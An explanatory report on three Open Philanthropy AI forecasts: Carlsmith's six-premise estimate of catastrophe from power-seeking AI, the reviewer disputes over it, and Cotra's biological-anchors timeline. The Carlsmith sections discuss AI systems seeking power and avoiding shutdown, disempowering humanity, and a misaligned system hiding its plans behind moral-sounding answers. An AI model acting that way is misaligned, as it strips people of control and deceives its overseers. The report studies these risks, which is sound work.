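# Worldview investigations: long research reports on AI risk

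## What a worldview investigation is and how one is written

A worldview investigation is a long research report that gives the author's best guess, usually a number, on a basic question on which a funder's strategy depends. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker whose staff published several such reports on artificial intelligence between 2020 and 2023. Typical questions are when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks about as well as human professionals (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe, and how fast the change will come. No experiment can settle these questions in advance, but a foundation that spends money on AI has to act on some view of them.

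### The funder and its questions

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. It has given more than $4 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025), partly because working with other donors had become a core part of its work. Its partnership with Good Ventures continues. The reports all appeared under the old name.

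This report covers three worldview investigations. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power over humans will cause a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed for transformative AI, meaning software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The estimates are the writers' own, and Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* (2024) states that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that its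 staff often disagree.

A grantmaker wants a date for AGI because the date affects what it should fund. Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an episode of his interview podcast, asked Cotra which decisions depended on the forecast. She said the threshold was whether there was a good case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and long led Open Philanthropy, had argued in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% by 2036, and her report partly tested that claim. If the case held up, Open Philanthropy would give AI more money relative to other threats. It could also fund more specific work, since it could probably name the institutions that would build the technology and the kind of model they would train. If transformative AI looked 40 to 80 years off, slower work would become more attractive, such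 as programmes for high-school students or broad public education, because the people to reach would be the parents of future AI researchers. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, a public question session, wrote that even the difference between a forecast of 2032 and one of 2050 would change Open Philanthropy's priorities.

Luke Muehlhauser, who now runs Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance, gave a broader reason in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022). He argued that even people who share the goal of reducing AI risk disagree about timelines, how hard AI is to control and what success would look like, and that this confusion makes it hard to tell which intermediate goals would lower the risk and which would raise it.

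Foundations still rarely do such research themselves. Cotra joined in 2016 and made her first grant in 2022. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, she said much of the demand for her reports came from Karnofsky, and that other leaders would probably have paid an outside institute to do the work. The demand faded after Karnofsky left in 2024. People still disagree about how much the reports influenced grants while the demand lasted.

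### Getting to a number

Muehlhauser defines a worldview investigation as a relatively thorough report that gives an initial, tentative, all-things-considered answer to a large strategic question, normally as a probability or a probability distribution. A report on a single consideration also qualifies if it should noticeably shift the answer to such a question. He first advises writers to be bold, addressing the large question directly and reaching a bottom-line figure "even though it's unjustified in many ways" and will need revision. He also tells them to avoid side issues that would not change the approximate result, however interesting, and to break a vague question into the parts that matter most, tying each to whatever evidence exists, which he expects to be weak.

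In a 2017 guide to research writing, Muehlhauser pointed out that readers interpret words such as "plausible" differently. This is a fair argument for insisting on a number. Two people can agree that a catastrophe is plausible while one has 2% in mind and the other 40%, and they won't notice until someone writes down a number. The danger is that a number can make an estimate look more certain than the reasoning behind it justifies.

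The figures in the three reports are mostly probabilities and amounts of computation. A **credence** is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who thinks rain on Saturday somewhat unlikely might have a credence of 30% in it. A **conditional probability** is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Suppose the organisers of an outdoor match would cancel it with probability 50% if it rained. The probability that it rains and they cancel is then the product of the two figures:

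P(rain and cancellation) = P(rain) × P(cancellation, given rain) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The second factor has to be the conditional probability. The overall chance of a cancellation might be only 20%, and multiplying by that would give 6%, which is far too low.

Computation is measured in **FLOP**, or floating-point operations. Each is one basic arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. Training an AI model takes so many that researchers compare totals by **orders of magnitude**, or factors of ten. A budget of $100,000 is two orders of magnitude larger than one of $1,000. Cotra told Filan that her middle estimates for training a transformative model ran from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A machine running at that speed would need about 300 million years to reach the lower total and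 ten million times as long to reach the higher one. Her model's full range covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

### Reasoning transparency

When estimates are this uncertain, readers need to know how much to rely on each number. Open Philanthropy uses the term "reasoning transparency" for writing that shows readers how confident the author is in each claim, and why. Muehlhauser's 2017 guide to the practice is built around the question of how far readers should change their minds because of an analysis. He thinks ordinary scientific papers make this hard to judge, because their authors seldom state how confident they are in particular claims and may cite a whole book without giving a page.

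He mainly recommends that authors do three things. They should open with a summary of the key takeaways, with links to the sections that argue for them. They should mark the considerations that matter most to the conclusion. And they should say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. The kinds of support he lists range from careful examination of studies the author feels qualified to assess, to shallow skimming of studies the author can barely assess, to a vague impression or a forgotten source the author remembers trusting. He does not ask for exhaustive documentation. He cites GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes, as an extreme that would take most analysts more effort than it is worth.

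Most of his examples come from his own earlier work, including a report on behavioural treatments for insomnia. In the main text of that report, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. He made this claim specific enough to check in a footnote, where he wrote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a stated kind, published online before October 2015. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that actigraphy, which estimates sleep from body movement, agrees well with the standard laboratory measure. He began that sentence with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" because he had read review articles and not the underlying studies.

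Muehlhauser guessed that developing a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, and that a large trial would cost $20 million to $50 million. He told readers that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by an order of magnitude. In the guide, he comments that he had "no basis whatsoever" for them.

Muehlhauser applied the same habit to a central result in his report on consciousness. He published probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious, next to a table comparing the species on four factors. He explained that he had produced the probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what seemed to be driving the intuition, and filled in the table afterwards. He added that he had little reason to think his judgments on the subject were well calibrated, meaning that things he calls 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the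 time.

A reader who knows all this can discount the number sensibly, and most publications don't disclose enough for that. But the disclosure doesn't make the number more reliable. It also sits in a footnote or a neighbouring sentence, so it is easily lost when somebody quotes the figure alone or multiplies it by another.

The practice grew out of a wider culture of openness at the organisation, which is now less open. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and even wrote publicly about the possible downsides of new hires. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that this "didn't scale well" and that openness is now one value among several.

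### Drafts, reviews and models

The work is slow. Muehlhauser thinks the unusually thorough analyses he learns most from often take one to five years of full-time work. His examples include OpenAI's papers on how AI performance improves with scale. Projects also tend to grow beyond their plans. Cotra set out to write a fairly simple evaluation of arguments from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but complications made it much longer. Part of the time goes into preparing for critics. Cotra told Wiblin that after months on a question she could usually hold a long, reasonable argument with sceptics who were either more or less worried than she was. She said Karnofsky wanted responses to the top ten counterarguments, and then to any replies to those responses.

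The reports are far longer than typical academic papers. Muehlhauser counts about 355,000 words, or 1,185 pages, in the five reports on when transformative AI will arrive, including Cotra's. His own report on consciousness has about 145,000 words, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has about 27,000. The totals include appendices but leave out blog posts, spreadsheets and notes from conversations.

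Authors circulate drafts well before they consider the work finished. Muehlhauser advises sending out early, scrappy versions for comment on substance and direction. Cotra and Carlsmith both released their reports publicly as drafts, and Carlsmith posted his as an online document and invited feedback. Open Philanthropy also commissioned written reviews from outside specialists and published them. An appendix to Davidson's earlier report on whether AI could bring about explosive economic growth links to reviews by economists and, according to Open Philanthropy, includes his exchanges with some of the sceptics. Unlike in journal peer review, where an editor can refuse a paper, the author decides when to publish, and readers get the objections along with the report. Open Philanthropy also sought criticism from strangers through an essay contest for new considerations that could change its views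 on AI timelines and AI risk, and chose six winning entries.

When a report relies on a calculation, the author publishes the calculation too. Cotra released a spreadsheet and Davidson an interactive web model, so readers who reject an assumption can replace it and see how the result changes. This works well for disputes about inputs, but is less helpful to critics who think the model has the wrong structure, because they have to build another one.

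### Does it have to be so long?

Muehlhauser defends the length of these reports. He has come to think that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, even when well done, because they cannot be thorough enough to persuade anyone or support later work. They may still help with narrower, tactical matters. His model of success is Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, Muehlhauser could not tell whether Khan was making real progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the key premises and the main ways they might fail, and that the premises together supported a particular set of policies.

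A commenter on the post found the claim "slightly odd" and argued that the example supported the opposite point. Khan had started with short papers, shared each one with the community for scrutiny, and written the long synthesis only once the larger picture was clear. To the commenter, that looked like the way research has always worked, with a field gradually putting together many narrow contributions that are open to criticism. An author who sets out to write one huge report gets less public debate along the way and commits to a line of thought before anyone knows whether it is promising.

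Muehlhauser granted that progress can be incremental, as Khan's had been, but he thought this approach almost never succeeds when different authors build on one another's minimal papers. Unlike strangers, a single author or team carries the context and unwritten knowledge from each paper into the next.

That reply changes the claim considerably. On this account, the same people need to work on a question for years, and the page count is a result of that. Muehlhauser's own list fits the revised claim better than the original. Carlsmith's report is about 90 pages, which is below the threshold. The 1,185 pages on timelines are five separate reports by a handful of colleagues, and Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from an earlier report by Carlsmith. Neither side offered evidence beyond a few examples.

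Cotra described three kinds of disagreement, and short work is enough for the first two. Sometimes a critic knows more about one input, such as the future price of hardware, and can do a solid study of it. The original author will often welcome the new figure and adopt it. Sometimes a critic models in detail a process that the author had only guessed at, which also tends to win acceptance, though more slowly. The most stubborn disputes come from differing intuitions about how much weight each consideration deserves. Cotra thought that most large and lasting disagreements about AI were of this third kind, and that shifting them often takes many hours of conversation between particular people. She also thought that her community put too little effort into the more tractable kinds of correction, which a 20-page paper can supply.

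Long reports can also go out of date before they are finished. Cotra remarked in the same session that facts gathered in 2021 were fairly likely to be obsolete by 2022, which is a problem for a report that takes two years to write. The history of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests a shift toward shorter work. Open Philanthropy once recommended a grant of $188,558 to Epoch for "worldview investigations". In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it was publishing shorter material every week because its audience is busy and the field is moving faster. It published 38 brief data analyses, each built around one graph, and 40 issues of a newsletter, while its output of reports and papers fell by 30% to 14. Its staff described the short pieces as a complement to longer reports.

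Muehlhauser uses them this way. In a comment printed in the same review, he wrote that AI timelines remain a crux for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking, and that the organisation has been working on an updated timelines analysis whose parameter values often come from Epoch's reports.

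## Carlsmith's report: the risk of catastrophe as a product of six probabilities

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has the simplest arithmetic of the three reports. It divides the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, assigns a probability to each and multiplies them. Carlsmith wrote that he cared less about the resulting number than about setting out the argument so that people could disagree with it productively.

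### The six premises

The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans on at least some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people.

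Carlsmith chose these properties because of an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, so a system that can work this out has a reason to seek them.

Each premise below has a deadline of 2070 and assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The percentages are Carlsmith's credences from April 2021.

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
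2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
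5. Disempowerment (40%): this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

Carlsmith based his figure for Timelines largely on other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion. His main doubt about Incentives was that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the useful work. On Alignment difficulty, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But the premise covers only the situations a deployed system would meet, and he found the difficulty there much harder to judge. He thought training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot.

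A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and to prompt some response, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the least careful developers to set the pace. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage was very far from the end of human control, so he gave Disempowerment only 40%.

The product is:

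0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The running total falls to 52% after Incentives, 21% after Alignment difficulty, 14% after High-impact failures and 5% after Disempowerment. The 14% figure means that in 2021 Carlsmith thought there was roughly a one in seven chance that power-seeking AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

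### Carlsmith's own cautions

Much of the report's last section explains why readers should treat these numbers with caution. Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market to settle them. He also listed ways a chain of premises can mislead. People may fail to imagine how their views would change if they learned that the earlier premises were true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra one lowers the product. And a catastrophe could still happen if a premise were false, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to. The product is therefore a lower bound, and he would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for the missing cases.

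Carlsmith also had two broader doubts that had less to do with the arithmetic. One was that the whole story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he thought such stories usually turn out wrong. The other was that most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

In an appendix, Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. These are weak checks, because he was used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his answers consistent. In a more informative footnote, he put low and high values into the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

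### Twelve reviewers, one questionnaire

Open Philanthropy sent the report to outside reviewers with a standard set of questions, so their answers can be compared to see how far people differ after reading the same argument. It asked them for a rough probability for each premise, as shown in the form Aschenbrenner (2021) filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments in this form, while an economist declined. Their estimates of the overall risk ran from 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. Soares answered the three-premise version. The median was just under 3%, and seven of the twelve came out below Carlsmith's 5%. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers, so the median is weak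 evidence of what experts in general believe. The answers to the separate premises are more useful, and the table compares Carlsmith's with those of Thorstad, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 40% | 75% |
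| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 44% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 65% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but his overall probability of catastrophe is about 230,000 times lower. Most of the difference comes from his estimates for Alignment difficulty, which is 400 times lower, and Disempowerment, which is 80 times lower.

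Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith on Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expected APS systems later, thought humanity would probably contain them, and doubted that a future they controlled would be so bad. He argued that the world already has powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, such as hostile states and large companies, and that competition keeps them in check. He added that if an AI system got out of control, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips to it. Carlsmith replied that no single human has taken over the world either, and that humans constantly compete with one another, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a group.

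The estimates for disempowerment in the table range from 0.5% to 95%. No experiment available in 2021 could have narrowed that range much, because the probability depends on how governments and companies would behave during a crisis that has never happened.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters (people chosen for strong records of accurate prediction) assess the same premises. Twenty-one of them wrote reviews. They first forecast alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

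Those medians were 80% for Timelines, 90% for Incentives, 58% for Alignment difficulty, 25% for High-impact failures, 5% for Disempowerment and 40% for Catastrophe. The median for the total was 1%. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build these systems and that the systems would be hard to align, but they disagreed with him about what would happen next. Multiplying their first four medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, not far from Carlsmith's 14%. Including the fifth gives only about a 0.5% chance of full disempowerment.

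Some of their answers are hard to reconcile. In a separate set of questions they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. The two terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether that was enough to explain the gap. Loose definitions, which he had warned about, affected the data. One participant gave two forecasts, based on two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them.

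Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters whose records are mostly on shorter-term questions. His estimate also already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He was especially unwilling to defer on Catastrophe, which he saw as largely a question of ethics. That is fair, but the disagreement over Catastrophe explains only a small part of the gap. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for Catastrophe, the product of their medians would still be 0.5%.

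### Do six steps make the answer too low?

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because of the **multiple-stage fallacy**. This is the alleged error of splitting an outcome into many steps and giving each too low a probability, which makes the product too low.

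The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the case, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016

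By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Silver's low initial estimate may still have been reasonable. His mistake was in the later probabilities, which he should have estimated for a candidate who had already won several contests. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring of 2016.

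Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied this to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step will give each one a probability of around 50%, which multiplies to about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of steps. When Soares tested himself, his quick answers multiplied to 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise version.

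Soares also thought Carlsmith should have divided survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those figures, but used them to show that cautiously giving each step a moderate probability makes whichever outcome requires many steps look unlikely.

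Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose own overall estimate was 30%, made a similar point about the number of developers. He argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to go wrong, while lasting safety requires that nobody deploys one that would, however many companies and governments could. He thought that if this is hard to achieve, very high probabilities for some premises may be right, but that people avoid them because they sound overconfident.

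Carlsmith answered that some claims do require many things to be true. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and breaking it into steps correctly shows this. The steps must match the claim's structure. He thought that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control, so he had not included those steps needlessly. He added that Soares's survival argument depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions, and that humanity might survive without one of them. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also noted that refusing to divide a claim into steps can hide how much it requires.

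*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out the opposite bias. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance gets a total of 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been about 10%.

Some evidence suggests that multiplying six probabilities, as Carlsmith does, gives a lower answer than estimating the total directly. Ben Garfinkel, a sceptical reviewer, commented on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his product of 0.4% had surprised him, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. The superforecasters' stated total of 1% is about five times the product of their medians, although a median of products need not equal a product of medians. Kokotajlo, Garfinkel and the superforecasters hold very different views, but all had products below their direct estimates. This doesn't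 show that the direct estimates are more accurate. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he too was sympathetic to the idea that the format biases estimates downward. He had separately told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for Disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may also be worlds where control fails completely.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad had asked as a reviewer for a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. He developed the objection in June 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

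- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many such agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many such agents would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's case needs the last of these claims, while its defenders mostly establish the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise value power but refuse to seek it in ways that conflict with other things it values.

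Thorstad argues that even if training produces misaligned systems, this does not show that they would be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The usual laboratory examples of misalignment involve simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Modern language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

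Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and shutdown removes nearly all of them. He replies that the number of possible reward assignments is little evidence of which ones training will produce. Similarly, a decently raised person is not likely to harm an old lady crossing the road just because there are far more ways to harm her than to help her.

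The best reply is that Carlsmith's premises require *some* deployed systems to seek power, with effects that add up, but do not require a wide range of agents to want world domination. In his answer to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith imagined many competing systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None of them aims to disempower humanity, but people lose control because they can no longer compete.

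GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence about motives. It shows that the model can state what people consider right, but a system with bad goals would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that such a system would hide its plans. Greater capability also doesn't always bring a system's goal closer to the one its designers intended. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an experiment in which more capable agents, given a badly specified goal, strayed further from what the designers wanted, sometimes suddenly.

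This reply keeps the argument viable but does not justify a figure of 40% for Alignment difficulty. Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence alone cannot justify that figure, and Carlsmith has since conceded that his report paid too little attention to how an AI system would weigh power against its other motives. But to justify the 0.1% in his original review, Thorstad would have to show that the claim is almost certainly false, and finding gaps in the argument for it does not show that.

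### Is it guesswork in disguise?

One criticism of the report is that it presents guesses as analysis, and its inputs are largely guesses. In October 2023, Hadshar judged the evidence for dangerous power-seeking to be "concerning but inconclusive". She found many cases of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no public example at the time of a misaligned system seeking power. The researchers she interviewed, all of whom worked on these risks, relied heavily on conceptual arguments. One gave such arguments 60% of the weight and empirical examples 40%, but said the split was somewhat made up.

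Multiplying the probabilities adds no evidence, and it compounds errors that all run in the same direction. If Carlsmith's first five credences were each ten percentage points too low, the answer would be 12%. If they were each ten points too high, it would be a little under 2%. Nobody could show that any of them is accurate to within ten points. Critics call Cotra's report unfalsifiable, and Carlsmith's is open to a similar charge because most of these credences will be impossible to check for decades.

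The report is open about all this, though, and a single overall guess would have relied on the same judgments without showing them. Because Carlsmith divided the question, readers can see that Aschenbrenner agreed with him about the difficulty of alignment but disagreed about the world's ability to respond. They can also see that a sceptic who wants to persuade the superforecasters' critics should argue about containment rather than timelines. Locating disagreements has so far done little to settle them. Carlsmith, for example, barely changed his mind after reading 21 superforecasters' reviews.

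When Carlsmith doubled his estimate in May 2022, he added the new total to the report but gave no new credences for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

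## Cotra's report: dating transformative AI by the computation it needs

Carlsmith thought it 65% likely that the AI systems he worried about would be feasible by 2070. Cotra's draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), tries to calculate when transformative AI (TAI) will become feasible. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds when that will be enough. To estimate the computation needed, she compares AI training with processes that have already produced intelligence, such as a child growing up or the evolution of animals. She calls these comparisons biological anchors.

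Cotra defines "transformative" AI as AI that would make the economy grow about 30% a year instead of 3%. She told Filan that she used the date when the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for when this happens. The proxy leaves out anything that might stop developers from using computation they could afford, such as regulation.

### Six comparisons

Three of the anchors assume a neural network of roughly brain size. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed. If engineers simply scaled up the designs of 2020 to run at that rate, the model would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger networks need more training examples, and she extrapolated how many from existing systems. The cost of training is then:

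training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the "horizon", meaning roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell how well it did. For predicting the next word of a text, it is about a second. For learning a difficult new skill from scratch, it could be months. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into short, medium and long ranges. The middle of her short range is 32 seconds, and her median number of examples is 22 trillion:

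10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2×10¹³ ≈ 7×10³⁰

This is close to the median of 10³¹ that she reports for short horizons.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems learn far less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals with brains like a tiny worm's were alive at any moment, and added up their computation since neurons first evolved.

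The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but with a horizon of years. Cotra argued against it by pointing out that mice have genomes of the same size. If the hypothesis were right, it should have cost only about $2 million to train a model that could pick up complex new skills, such as video games, as it went along. Researchers had tried to build such models without success.

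| Anchor | What it compares AI training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting up to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
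| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's credences. She set them partly by judging there was a 90% chance that the computation of evolution or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon figure or less would be. She then divided the rest among the anchors by how plausible each seemed. She also ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and marked down those up to 10²⁷, because companies could already afford runs near the bottom of that range, and she expected that one of them would have produced a transformative model if such a run could do it.

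These figures describe what training would have required with the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends. In her best-guess spreadsheet, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion by 2025, and the cost doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the leading economy's GDP. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the computation needed about every 2.5 years.

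Epoch AI summarises the resulting forecast as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra usually rounded the median to 2050. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. Her main reason was that she no longer thought transformative AI required a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the rest. She also thought such a system might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made the short horizons more plausible.

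### The input that went wrong

**Effective compute** is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation as last year, and new methods make each operation twice as useful, effective compute has grown sixfold. This measure combines Cotra's three trends into one growth rate.

A simplified example, with a single requirement and constant growth, shows how much depends on that rate. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵, a little above the medium-horizon anchor. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude, and the time to close it is:

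years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

Starting from 2020, this takes about 22 years (until 2042) if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years (until 2032) if it grows 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's own median is later than 2042 because in her model spending grows more slowly after 2025.

Both growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had explained the report at length in 2022. Cotra's inputs implied the lower rate, and the higher one is Epoch AI's estimate from data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans. Alexander found that Cotra's forecasts of growth in spending and the falling price of computation were close, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She had left out the lengthening of training runs, which added a little more growth. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by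 about 30% a year, and Epoch's figure was 200%.

That one input accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. In the simplified example, correcting it alone shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later extension of the model, he got an estimated AGI date of 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the other three main components of her model, and that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They retrained the best openly available models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about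 every 16 months.

Cotra then lowered this rate. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like ImageNet but could not yet measure progress on a transformative task, which might also need advances in vision, language and movement together. Her argument was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and according to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

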